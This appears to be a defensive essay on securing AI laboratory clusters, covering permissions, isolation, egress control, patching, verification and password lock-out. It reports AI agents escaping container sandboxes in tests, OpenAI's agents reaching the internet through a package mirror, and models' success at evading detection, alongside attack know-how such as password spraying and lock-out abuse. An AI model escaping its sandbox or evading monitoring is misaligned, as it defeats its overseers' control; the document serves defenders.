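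A path in the graph shows what an intruder could do, but not whether anyone has done it. To detect abuse, *JANUS* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines the permission graph with records of what programs do as they run. This cut false alarms by about 14%, but the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of malicious activity it finds, was only 0.37 out of 1. If the two shares were equal, about 63% of alarms would be false, and the detector would miss about 63% of the malicious activity. Removing a dangerous path is much more reliable than watching for someone using it.

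### What frontier models found in AISI's cloud

A graph search finds only paths whose arrows somebody thought to include. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise to look for the missing arrows. The institute's staff used several frontier models to search for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its research platform on Amazon's cloud. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. The simulated attacker started as an ordinary researcher with a command line on a virtual machine and tried to gain more permissions, reach colleagues' data or steal credentials.

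The staff tried three methods: having a model only read the source code, letting a model probe the live system by itself, and having a security researcher direct a model and approve each action. The first was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports of serious problems, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Sorting the reports took so much of the most experienced engineers' time that this method became the most labour-intensive.

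Both of these found the same previously unknown flaw in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could chain five independent steps to reach other users' workloads and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the flaw using under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials and some unexpected traffic.

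The exercise covered one platform, and AISI does not report how often the models failed, so the result can't show how many clusters have a similar flaw. But for only £150, any operator can search for such chains after every major change, and so can anyone who steals a researcher's login. The operator has the advantage of starting first, with the source code and the full list of permissions.

When flaws are cheap to find, checking them can also become the bottleneck. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a companion exercise in which nine British government organisations searched their public code with frontier models. In a month they made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were already known and had other protections in place, and the models produced candidates far faster than people could check them.

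### The confused deputy

Damage can occur even when every permission is set correctly. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

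The user had no right to touch the billing file, but the compiler did, and it acted on the user's behalf. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it has authority from two sources and no way to specify which one applies to a request. An access list on the billing file does not help, since the compiler makes the request. With capabilities, the user would have to give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of its name. The user has no ticket for the billing file, so could not give the compiler one.

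A cluster's package mirror can easily become a confused deputy. Suppose training jobs may not connect to the internet but may request software from the mirror, which may connect to the internet to fetch it. If a job can specify where the mirror fetches from, it can reach the internet through the mirror. Both checks succeed because the job may call the mirror and the mirror may make the connection, but no check covers whether this job may cause this connection. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package mirror in July 2026.

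The operator can reduce the problem by having the mirror accept only the names of approved packages, never addresses. Splitting the mirror into two programs gives stronger protection. One program downloads approved packages on a schedule and takes no requests from jobs. The other serves the stored copies to jobs and has no connection to the internet, so even a flaw in its code does not immediately give a job a way out. Researchers then have to wait for new packages, which is a real drawback in a field that changes weekly, but a minor one for sandboxes where agents run unsupervised.

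Kubernetes can act as a confused deputy. A user who may create pods but not read secrets can create a pod that mounts any secret in its namespace, and Kubernetes will fetch the secret for it. The KubeKeeper system encrypts each secret and gives the key only to the pods the secret is meant for, so other pods get an unreadable copy.

### Proving what a policy allows

Large organisations have thousands of access rules, and people who read them one at a time miss how they interact. Amazon's Zelkova translates cloud access policies into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Amazon also developed Cedar, an open-source policy language that leaves out loops and other features that would make this kind of analysis unreliable.

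Suppose a laboratory requires that only its training and evaluation teams can read checkpoints. Write Q(r) for "request r comes from one of those teams" and P(r) for "the policy allows r to read a checkpoint". The solver looks for a request that satisfies

P(r) ∧ ¬Q(r)

meaning one that the policy allows and the requirement forbids. If the policy allows reading by the training team and by any job whose name begins with "eval-", the solver might return a visitor's job called eval-1. The laboratory can then change the rule to test for the evaluation team instead of the job's name. If the solver now proves that no such request exists, the proof covers every possible team and job name, which no amount of testing could do.

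The proof covers only the policy. Bishop calls a model "safe" if a right cannot leak in it, and a system "secure" only if the model is safe and the system implements it correctly. In Amazon's own sandbox service, six pods reached the internet because nothing enforced the label that forbade it. Cedar's developers test their production code by comparing it, on millions of random inputs, with a model of the language written in the proof checker Lean. This tests the code that evaluates a policy, but not whether every service in the cluster calls that code.

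The solver also does not check whether a request's attributes are true. If visitors can label their own jobs as the evaluation team's, the checkpoints are exposed even though the proof is correct. The proof applies only to the current policy, so the solver should run again before every change, together with the graph search for identities that could change the policy.

### Requiring two people

Some identities must still be able to do dangerous things, such as appoint an administrator, copy model weights out of the cluster or turn off its logs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended "separation of privilege", which means requiring two keys to open a lock, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. In a cluster, one administrator requests the action and a second approves it with their own hardware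 key. An intruder who has taken over one administrator's laptop can then request the action but can't carry it out without the second administrator's approval.

The burden of approvals depends on how often people have to ask for them. Suppose 40 actions a day need approval, and each takes the approver three minutes and keeps the requester waiting for 20 minutes. The laboratory's approvers then spend a total of two hours a day on requests, and its requesters spend over 13 hours waiting. Over 200 working days, the approvers see 8,000 requests, possibly all genuine, and they will learn to click "approve" without reading them.

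Approving requests out of habit is a serious weakness against an intruder that can keep asking. If approvers accept 5% of malicious requests, and each decision is independent, an intruder that makes 14 requests has a better than even chance of at least one approval. A language model can write 14 different, plausible justifications in seconds. When an approver refuses a request as suspicious, the system should therefore freeze the requester's account until somebody has spoken to them in person, so that an intruder gets only one attempt.

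Two-person approval is worth requiring for perhaps two or three actions a week, few enough that each one is unusual and gets real attention. Routine work should use narrow permissions that need no approval. The approver should also see a system-generated description of the change, because an intruder can write anything in the justification. For a new permission, the system can generate this description from the permission graph. If someone asks to let release-bot create pods in the platform namespace "to speed up updates", the screen should show that every notebook in the cluster would gain a path to administrator.

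When two people must approve an action, the cluster must refuse it until it has verified both signatures. If approval is only a message in a chat channel, an intruder with an administrator's permissions can ignore it. Laboratories also need a way to act in an emergency when the second person is unreachable. A sealed credential can let one administrator proceed alone for an hour, as long as using it immediately alerts everyone else who could have approved.

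## Closing the routes around the login

Software enforces every login, permission check and two-person approval, and an attacker who can exploit a flaw in that software may not need a credential. An authentication bypass makes a program skip its login check or accept a false answer. A code-execution flaw is usually worse, because the program mishandles the attacker's input and runs the attacker's instructions with its own permissions. Hardware keys and short-lived tokens don't protect against either kind of flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions one such flaw, which Astra found during outside testing. It let an unauthenticated user read and modify any data in a widely used cloud database.

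Operators can isolate programs from one another, reduce the number an intruder can reach, patch quickly and, for a few critical parts, prove the code correct.

### What keeps tenants apart

A tenant is any user, team or customer whose work the cluster must keep separate from everyone else's. A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one server.

| Layer | What separates tenants | What an intruder gains by breaking it |
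|---|---|---|
| Application, such as a notebook server | Checks in the program's own code | Other users' data in that program |
| Container | Kernel settings that limit what its processes can see and use | Often the whole worker |
| Kernel | Memory protection and permission checks | Every container that shares the kernel |
| Virtual machine | A separate kernel for each tenant | Only that tenant's own machine, until the hypervisor fails too |
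| Hypervisor | Its own code and the processor's support for virtual machines | Every virtual machine on the server |
| Shared accelerator | The driver, firmware and hardware partitions | Weights and data in the accelerator's memory |
| Management controller | A dedicated network and a separate login | The whole server, beneath its operating system |

An intruder doesn't have to break these in order. A training job in a container communicates directly with the accelerator's driver, and a server's operating system can often communicate with the management controller on its board.

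### Containers and microVMs

Code in a container sends its requests, known as system calls, to the worker's kernel. It can escape if the operator has set the container's limits too loosely, or if the kernel mishandles one of several hundred kinds of system call. Code in a microVM sends its system calls to the microVM's own kernel. To reach the worker, it must also get past the hypervisor, which exposes little more than a simple virtual disk and network card. A third option, gVisor, handles most system calls in a separate program, so fewer reach the worker's kernel.

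*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 18 containers, each with a known weakness. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half their attempts, but never in the hardest tasks. Many of the attempts cost around a dollar. Within two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from every container at least once in five tries, with a token budget 40 times as large. An operator who makes a common configuration mistake should therefore expect a capable agent to find it. The results don't give the odds of escape from a well-kept container, because the researchers had planted the weaknesses and nobody was watching for intruders.

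Britain's National Cyber Security Centre treats a hypervisor as the minimum for strong isolation, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove unneeded permissions. This rule is sensible for AI agents and visitors' code. A laboratory that owns its servers can run microVMs directly on them, so it doesn't have Amazon's reason for sharing a kernel. Each microVM needs memory for another kernel, and attaching a GPU to one takes extra work, though coding agents rarely need a GPU in their sandbox. Researchers' own training jobs can reasonably stay in containers, as long as they don't share workers with untrusted code.

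### Weights in a shared accelerator

While a model is answering requests, its weights sit in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026) lists three threats to them there: another tenant's virtual machine, a GPU outside the job that shares the same high-speed links, and a device that listens on the server's internal wiring. Common serving software makes theft easier by keeping the weights in large unbroken blocks and reading them in a predictable order. CloakLM breaks up the blocks and shuffles them, which makes stolen weights harder to reassemble, but an intruder who also learns the order can undo the shuffle.

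Confidential computing gives stronger protection. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that even the hypervisor cannot read it, and signs a statement of which software is running. A key service can then release the decryption key for the weights only to approved software. According to Irregular, which published a design for such systems with Anthropic, RAND's report on securing model weights strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need protection from states. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that current versions were not built to survive sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights, do all the computation on them and accept only a minimal set of requests. Until someone builds one, the simplest precaution is to keep untrusted code off any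 accelerator or group of linked accelerators that holds valuable weights.

### The controller on the server board

In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, an authentication bypass in MegaRAC, AMI software that runs the management controllers of many server brands. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw had the maximum severity score of 10.0.

The controller accepted requests from the management network and from the server's own operating system. It trusted requests that seemed to come from the server, but it determined their origin from information the sender had written into the request. Anyone who could reach the interface could therefore pose as the server and become an administrator without a password. Greenbone, another security company, classes this as a familiar kind of mistake, because senders can often forge the address a program uses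 to identify them.

Eclypsium's *A Historic First* lists what an intruder could do next: control the server remotely, alter its firmware, destroy components with excess voltage, or make it restart endlessly. Security software on the server would not detect this, because the controller works beneath the operating system. Reinstalling the operating system may not help either. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that malicious controller firmware on a rented server could remain when the server passed to the next customer. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA has also added the flaw to its list of those that attackers have exploited, the first management controller flaw to appear there.

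A dedicated management network blocks only one of the two routes. An intruder with root on a worker can still try the controller from inside the server, so the operator should turn off the internal interface wherever nothing needs it. The controllers also shouldn't be able to connect to one another. If 10,000 of them share an open network, an intruder on one can attack the other 9,999. The switches can block these direct attacks by letting each controller connect only to the administrators' gateway.

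### Segmentation, egress control and one-way links

Segmentation means dividing a network into zones and refusing every connection that isn't on a list. A worker might need to reach storage, the scheduler and the other workers in its job, and nothing else. The switches or separate network cards should enforce the list, since an intruder with root on a worker can rewrite any firewall that runs there.

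Egress control applies the same rule to outgoing connections. Sandboxes for unsupervised agents usually don't need an internet connection. Jobs that do need one can connect through a proxy, a program that forwards requests to approved destinations. But a proxy can have flaws too, as OpenAI's package mirror did.

Limiting outgoing data helps even when the intruder controls an approved route. For example, a connection of 10 megabits per second can carry about 300,000 tokens of text a second, enough for a model to answer some 6,000 people at once. Copying two terabytes of model weights through it would take 18.5 days, or just under five if the intruder first compressed them to a quarter of their size. The limit would not protect a signing key, however, which is small enough to send out in a fraction of a second.

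*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a way to audit the data that leaves a cluster. Devices on every wire between the cluster and the outside world hash all the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash and check it. The hashing doesn't stop a theft, but it makes a theft hard to deny. A gateway also removes signals that hashes can't expose, such as messages hidden in the timing of packets.

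A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, for example an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. No software flaw can reverse it. A diode that points into a cluster delivers datasets and lets nothing back out. One that points out can carry logs to a separate machine, and an intruder on that machine cannot use the link to get into the cluster. The sender receives no acknowledgement, so it has to send data more than once or add error correction. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes an isolated AI terminal that receives broadcasts and has no return path to any network. A cluster that serves remote customers can't be isolated this way because it has to send answers back, and an intruder can hide data in those answers.

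### How well AI finds unknown flaws

Most of these barriers depend on code that contains flaws nobody has found yet. Before 2026, finding and exploiting such flaws in well-protected software took rare human skill. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April, was the first clear sign that this was changing, and OpenAI's Astra went further. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level at which the company's safety framework requires protections even during development. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the company's first at this level.

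A model is Critical under that framework if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

The most telling tests targeted a widely used browser and operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, but suggested no ideas. In 29 hours, Astra combined several previously unknown browser flaws to run code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra went from ordinary user access to root access on the operating system in less than 12 hours. A kernel flaw of that kind is often enough to escape from a container.

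OpenAI also tested 22 programs modelled on parts of its own systems. All but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. Astra broke four of five runtimes (programs that execute other code), five of 14 file readers and one of three egress proxies. GPT-5.6 Sol broke a single runtime. OpenAI says it doesn't rely on this software alone and surrounds it with containers and hardened virtual machines.

Some of the evidence is weaker. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known browser flaws, but OpenAI thinks the score was inflated because Astra remembered some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that. On 20 more recent flaws it still did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days. Irregular, which tested Astra independently, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, though its targets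 may have been harder than OpenAI's, or Astra may have had less time. OpenAI's published evidence on hardened systems covers only one browser and one kernel, which is too little to establish its claim about "many" such systems. An operator would still be unwise to assume that a hardened cluster is safe from Astra.

### Finding is faster than patching

Defenders can use the same models. After the browser and kernel tests, Astra wrote reports and patches for the software's maintainers. But training models to refuse attackers has made access a problem for defenders, whom the models also refuse. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted defenders, answered 95%.

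Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that disclosures of flaws for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports from the same analysis that flaws found by AI are also more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that the number of exploitations has almost doubled.

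In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck said in July that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. The 1% figure is somewhat reassuring for an average company but less so for a laboratory that a state has singled out, because that attacker needs only one flaw that works on the laboratory's cluster, and the figure includes only attacks that somebody noticed.

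Patching is now the slow part of closing routes around the login. In July Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. In November outages hit Microsoft, Apple and several other large organisations within a week, which suggested that hurried patches were breaking systems. Delaying installation is also dangerous, because attackers can study a released patch to find the flaw it fixes. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an AI framework built to analyse patches for this purpose.

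The MegaRAC flaw gives an idea of how long patching a cluster can take. AMI released its fix on 11 March 2025, but server makers had to issue their own updates before operators could install it. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records that the flaw joined CISA's list on 25 June and that federal agencies had until 16 July to act. That deadline fell 18 weeks after AMI's fix, while Astra needed only half a day to attack a kernel without a patch to guide it.

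Kernel patches usually require a restart, and operators are reluctant to interrupt a training run that has three weeks left. But if the training program saves a checkpoint every hour, restarting immediately loses half an hour of work on average, plus the time to start again. Losing that time is much better than leaving a known flaw open for three weeks. To guard against faulty patches, the operator can switch off the vulnerable feature immediately, try the patch on 1% of the workers for a few hours, and then restart the rest.

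### Three layers and a thousand attempts

Operators often answer the problem of unknown flaws with more layers. Suppose an intruder has to pass a network filter, a microVM and a permission check, and each independently stops 90% of attempts. The chance that one attempt passes all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%, which sounds excellent. But if the intruder makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. At a dollar per attempt, that costs $1,000. Two more independent layers of the same strength would bring the figure down to about 1%.

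The layers are seldom independent. Suppose all three run on the same Linux kernel, and one attempt in 100 exploits a kernel flaw that defeats them all together. Tested separately, each layer still stops 90% of attempts. If c is the chance of hitting the shared flaw and q is the chance of passing a layer in some other way, then c + (1 − c)q = 0.1. With c = 0.01, q is about 0.091. The chance of passing all three is now

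c + (1 − c)q³ ≈ 0.0107

which is 11 times as high as before. The intruder reaches an even chance of success after 65 attempts instead of 693. A fourth layer on the same kernel would hardly help, since it would lower the chance per attempt only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Moving one of the existing layers to different software would help far more. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies this idea to checking what a data centre has computed, by repeating samples of the work on several different trusted systems.

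The multiplication also fails if an intruder that passes the first layer can stay there unnoticed and attack the second from its new position. If each of three layers takes ten attempts on average, this intruder needs 30 in all, while one that had to start again after every failure would need 1,000. So layers multiply only if somebody detects and removes the intruder between attempts. Irregular offers slightly encouraging evidence on detection, having found that Astra was far better than Sol at finding flaws but no better at evading detection, with evasion success rates of 52% and 51%.

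Software either has a given flaw or doesn't, so a layer's "90%" isn't a fixed property like the strength of a steel beam.

### What seL4 proves

Formal verification aims to produce a software layer that an intruder cannot get through. Engineers specify precisely what a program may do, then construct a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that the program never does anything else. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls such methods the gold standard for high-assurance software.

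The best-known example is seL4, a kernel that does little more than separate programs and control how they communicate. It uses capabilities, the unforgeable tickets described earlier, so a program can access only what it holds a ticket for. One of its main proofs covered 8,830 lines of C, whereas Linux has tens of millions. seL4 comes closer than any ordinary kernel to meeting Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse completely.

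The argument has three links:

1. The specification isolates programs from one another. For confidentiality, take two states of the machine, s and t, that look identical to program A. After the kernel's next step they must still look identical to A. Nothing that another program keeps secret can then affect what A sees, unless the operator has connected the two.
2. The C code obeys the specification. Everything the code can do, for any input, is something the specification allows.
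3. The binary code that the processor runs means the same as the C code.

According to the seL4 project, these proofs also rule out whole classes of programming error, including the memory mistakes behind many code-execution flaws.

The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of hand-written machine code are correct. In *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy*, Heiser (2019) listed three gaps that remained at the time: nobody had verified how the kernel initialises itself, the proofs treated the processor's memory caches only in outline, and they did not exclude timing channels. A timing channel lets one program learn about another from how long things take, for instance because both use the same cache.

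The specification can also be wrong. If AMI had specified "accept requests from the server without a password" and defined those requests by information that the sender supplies, code proven to meet the specification would still have had the MegaRAC flaw. A proof also doesn't protect the weights if operators give the wrong program a ticket to them, because seL4 would let that program use it.

A laboratory cannot simply replace Linux with seL4, because GPU drivers and training software are built for Linux. It can run Linux in virtual machines on top of seL4, which separates the virtual machines from each other but cannot prevent break-ins within each one.

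Verification has spread slowly because it can take experts years for even a modest program. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to cut this to days with AI. Galois and Math, Inc., with money from RAND, will try to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, the part of Linux that sets up a common kind of encrypted connection. If they fail, they will publish what stopped them. But WireGuard uses Curve25519, one of the elliptic curves now under suspicion, to agree on keys. Even a flawless proof of the code wouldn't protect the connection if somebody can break the curve.

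### RAND's inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies these ideas to a whole building. The facility would only run finished models (inference) and aim to protect them from the most capable states, the top level on RAND's scale. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, links them with data diodes, and calls for formally verified rules for what passes between them. Each component has as few features as possible, and engineers would use formal methods on the most important components.

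*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a slide deck by a RAND researcher and a security consultant, describes how a team reached similar choices. The team listed the steps the work requires, cut every one it could do without, and only then decided what each remaining part had to enforce. It concluded that adding controls to general-purpose systems has "limited upside".

Comer and Young's version gives up most of what makes a cluster convenient. It has fixed software, custom equipment, no networking and almost nobody on site, and its users must accept delays and interruptions. Researchers couldn't train a model there, since training means changing the code every day. An agent running there couldn't browse the web. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says one could be built now with proven technology, but it calls for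 a detailed design and a prototype as next steps, so nobody yet knows how well the idea works in practice.

### Can a proof hold against a far abler attacker?

The optimists' main argument is that a proof covers every possible input, including those the designers never imagined, so no attacker, however clever, can find a counterexample. Omohundro, a computer scientist who has long argued for provably safe systems, expects AI to produce verified designs quickly and cheaply. He thinks provable hardware protections would allow hard limits on the computing power available to AI systems and on their ability to copy themselves. If he's right, stronger AI would help defenders at least as much as attackers, because defenders could prove a small component correct once and then install it everywhere.

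Sceptics accept the theorem but doubt that it describes the real machine. A proof about code relies on a model of the hardware, and real chips have properties that the model omits. Researchers have already read secrets by measuring how long operations take, and flipped bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. A much more capable attacker might find effects that no human has thought of, and designers can't estimate how many remain. The attacker could also tamper with the equipment before delivery or persuade an operator to change the configuration.

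Both arguments seem right, but about different attackers. An intruder that can only send messages over a network has few ways to exploit a chip's physical quirks, so a verified program at the entrance should hold up well even if the intruder is brilliant. A model that runs on the cluster's own processors is much harder to contain, because it can choose computations that affect timing, power and memory, and because people read its answers. A proof is still worth having against such a model, but the operator should also keep the model off any hardware that holds signing keys or another model's weights.

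## Locking out: limits on guessing, revocation and eviction

Isolation and patching keep many intruders out, but some keep trying and some succeed. The operator therefore has to limit guesses at the login page, revoke any working credential an intruder holds, and evict intruders from every machine they control.

### How many guesses to allow

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set an upper limit of 100 consecutive failed attempts with one authenticator on one account. The login service must then disable that authenticator until its owner registers it again. NIST chose 100 partly because that many guesses at a random six-digit code have a one in 10,000 chance of success.

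Passwords are much easier to guess, because many people choose the same ones. *Investigating the Distribution of Password Choices* (Malone and Maher, 2011) analyses the passwords of 32.6 million users, which leaked from the website RockYou in 2009. For *Science of Guessing*, Bonneau (2012) counted how often each password occurred among 69.3 million Yahoo users, without seeing the passwords themselves. The table applies both sets of figures to an organisation with 50,000 accounts.

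| Most common passwords tried on each account | Accounts guessed (RockYou) | Accounts guessed (Yahoo) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 446 (0.89%) | 540 (1.08%) |
| 3 | 685 (1.37%) | no figure |
| 10 | 1,026 (2.05%) | about 910 (1.8%) |

An attacker who tries three passwords on every account gets into 685 of them, and no account comes near 100 failures. Security staff call this attack password spraying. Employees of an AI laboratory probably choose better passwords than RockYou's users did, but if their passwords were a tenth as likely to be guessed, the attacker would still get into about 68 accounts.

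A stricter limit helps less than one might expect. Blocki and Liu (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets*, give a way to calculate the benefit. Let p₁ be the share of users with the most common password, p₂ the share with the next, and so on. An attacker who knows these shares and makes G guesses at a random account succeeds with probability

λ(G) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_G

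Lowering the limit from G to H therefore protects a share λ(G) − λ(H) of the accounts. On the RockYou figures, lowering it from ten guesses to three would protect 341 accounts out of 50,000. With a limit of one guess, an attacker would still get into 446 accounts, and every user who mistyped their password would be locked out.

The operator has to eliminate common passwords. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* require login services to reject any password on a blocklist of common or leaked ones. The list should cover whatever an attacker is likely to try before reaching the guessing limit, and a much longer list adds little. The requirements also set a minimum of 15 characters for a password used without a second factor. Milder rules may not help. Bonneau found that a six-character minimum and a strength meter at Yahoo made almost no difference to online guessing. Malone and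 Maher suggest randomly refusing popular passwords until the distribution evens out. If 50,000 people's passwords were spread evenly over just a million possibilities, an attacker making ten guesses at each account would get into an average of 0.5 accounts.

Attackers can also get around limits on consecutive failures. NIST recommends resetting the count when the owner logs in, so an attacker facing a limit of ten can make nine guesses after each of the owner's logins, or about 2,250 in a working year. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of a widely used standard for web software, allows up to 100 failures an hour, or 876,000 a year. In Malone and Maher's data, the million most common RockYou passwords included the passwords of close to 40% of the users in other leaked lists. For each account, an operator should therefore keep a second count of failures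 that runs for months and doesn't reset when the owner logs in.

Attackers can easily avoid limits on guesses from each internet address. They could send the 150,000 guesses in the three-password attack from 10,000 hijacked home connections, each making one guess every two days, and finish within a month. The login service is more likely to detect the attack if it counts failures across all accounts and how often the same wrong password is tried on different ones. It should store only keyed hashes of the wrong passwords, or it will build up a list of employees' mistyped passwords.

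### Guesses made with a language model

A language model can tailor its guesses to each person. In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, Zou, An and Wang (2025) trained models on leaked passwords and gave them personal details of the kind found in other leaks. Within 100 guesses, the number NIST allows, the models found the passwords of 12.5% to 31.6% of ordinary users, depending on the dataset. By comparison, the 100 most common passwords in Malone and Maher's small Hotmail list covered about 5% of its users.

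Most of that improvement comes from the personal details. The language model beat the best earlier program that used the same kind of information by 15% to 46%, and its lead was smaller when neither had personal details. General-purpose models without this training do badly. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) found that small ones guessed under 1.5% of passwords, though this is weak evidence about frontier models. AI probably helps attackers more by collecting personal details than by guessing from them, since an agent can read every employee's public profile, old forum posts and leaked records.

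A limit of 100 is therefore too high for passwords, even if it suits six-digit codes. Ten would be more sensible for cluster accounts. A blocklist of common passwords won't catch a password made from someone's dog's name and year of birth, but tailored guesses won't work against a random password from a password manager.

### Stolen password databases

None of these limits applies to a thief who has copied the password database and can test guesses on their own computers. For each account, a well-run login service stores a random value called a salt and the output of a hash function applied to the salt and password together, rather than the password itself. The thief has to guess a password, hash it with the account's salt and compare the result with the stored one. Because every account has a different salt, each calculation tests one guess against one account only.

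Protection then depends on how much computation each guess takes. Blocki and Liu show that an ideal attacker making 130 million guesses per account would crack at least 72.7% of RockYou's passwords. If the service used a fast hash that a graphics processor can compute ten billion times a second, those guesses would take 13 milliseconds per account. With a deliberately slow hash that occupies one processor core for a tenth of a second, they would take 150 days on one core. An intruder who had taken over 10,000 of the cluster's own cores could make them in 22 minutes. Repeating this for all 50,000 accounts would take about two years, so the intruder would presumably start with the administrators.

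Repeating a fast hash many times gives weaker protection than the number of repetitions suggests, because an attacker can build chips that do nothing but compute that hash. Memory-hard functions such as Argon2 also make each guess use a lot of memory, which is expensive to provide on any chip. NIST also recommends hashing each result again with a secret key kept in a hardware module, so that a thief who has the database but not the key can't test any guesses.

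Password-cracking programs could still improve considerably. On passwords from the hosting company 000webhost, any of the leading programs would have cracked at most 14% with 8.4 million guesses. Blocki and Liu prove that an attacker who knew how likely each password was would have cracked at least 39% with the same number. AI may close some of that gap, so operators should decide how much computation each password hash requires based on this ideal attacker rather than today's programs.

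Random 128-bit keys don't have this problem, because they have no popular values for a model to learn. Even at a trillion guesses a second, finding one would take about 5 × 10^18 years on average.

### Using lock-out against the real users

Anyone who can reach the login page can also deliberately lock other people out. If a laboratory has 2,000 employees and freezes an account after ten failures, an attacker can freeze every account with 20,000 wrong passwords, which takes just over three minutes at 100 a second. Temporary freezes reduce the harm from a single burst, and the NIST control reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.08* notes that most automatic lock-outs are temporary for this reason. But if each freeze lasts 15 minutes, an attacker could keep everyone out indefinitely by entering 22 wrong passwords a second. An intruder already inside the cluster could use this to keep the response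 team out while it worked.

To make this harder, NIST suggests that the login service set a test that bots should fail, impose waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour, or treat an attempt from the owner's usual laptop differently from one made on another continent. Capable AI makes bot tests much less useful, and long waits can themselves keep the owner out.

A better solution is to ask for the hardware key before the password. An attacker without the key never reaches the password check, so they cannot add to the count of failed attempts. The key may also need a PIN, for which NIST allows at most ten consecutive wrong entries. An attacker could use up those entries only by holding the key or controlling the computer it is plugged into.

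### Why revoked tokens keep working

NIST also requires operators to have a way to disable a lost hardware key as soon as its owner reports the loss. But the identity provider may have issued tokens to that person a few minutes earlier, and services that check only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting them. Microsoft's access tokens last one hour by default, according to its *Continuous access evaluation*. Microsoft also says that when an administrator deletes a user's account, its development service Azure DevOps may take up to an hour to detect the deletion unless it is notified some other way.

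Binding a token to a private key restricts where the token works but doesn't remove outdated permissions (API Evangelist, 2026). A dismissed employee who has a bound token and the matching key can use both until the token expires.

An operator can shorten the delay in several ways, but each adds work for some part of the system. The table uses an example cluster with 20,000 running programs, 500 services and 100,000 requests a second.

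| Method | Longest delay in normal operation | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that last an hour | 1 hour | About 6 new tokens a second |
| Tokens that last five minutes | 5 minutes | About 67 new tokens a second |
| A list of revoked tokens that every service downloads every 30 seconds | 30 seconds | About 17 downloads a second |
| Asking the identity provider about every request | Almost none | 100,000 lookups a second |
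| Notices sent to every service when something changes | Usually seconds, sometimes minutes | 500 messages for each change |

Short token lifetimes are the simplest way to revoke access, but they make the cluster depend on the identity provider. If tokens last five minutes, a six-minute outage stops every program that relies on them. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes first, but according to Graslie in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, this hurt performance and reliability, and tokens still worked for a time after access was revoked.

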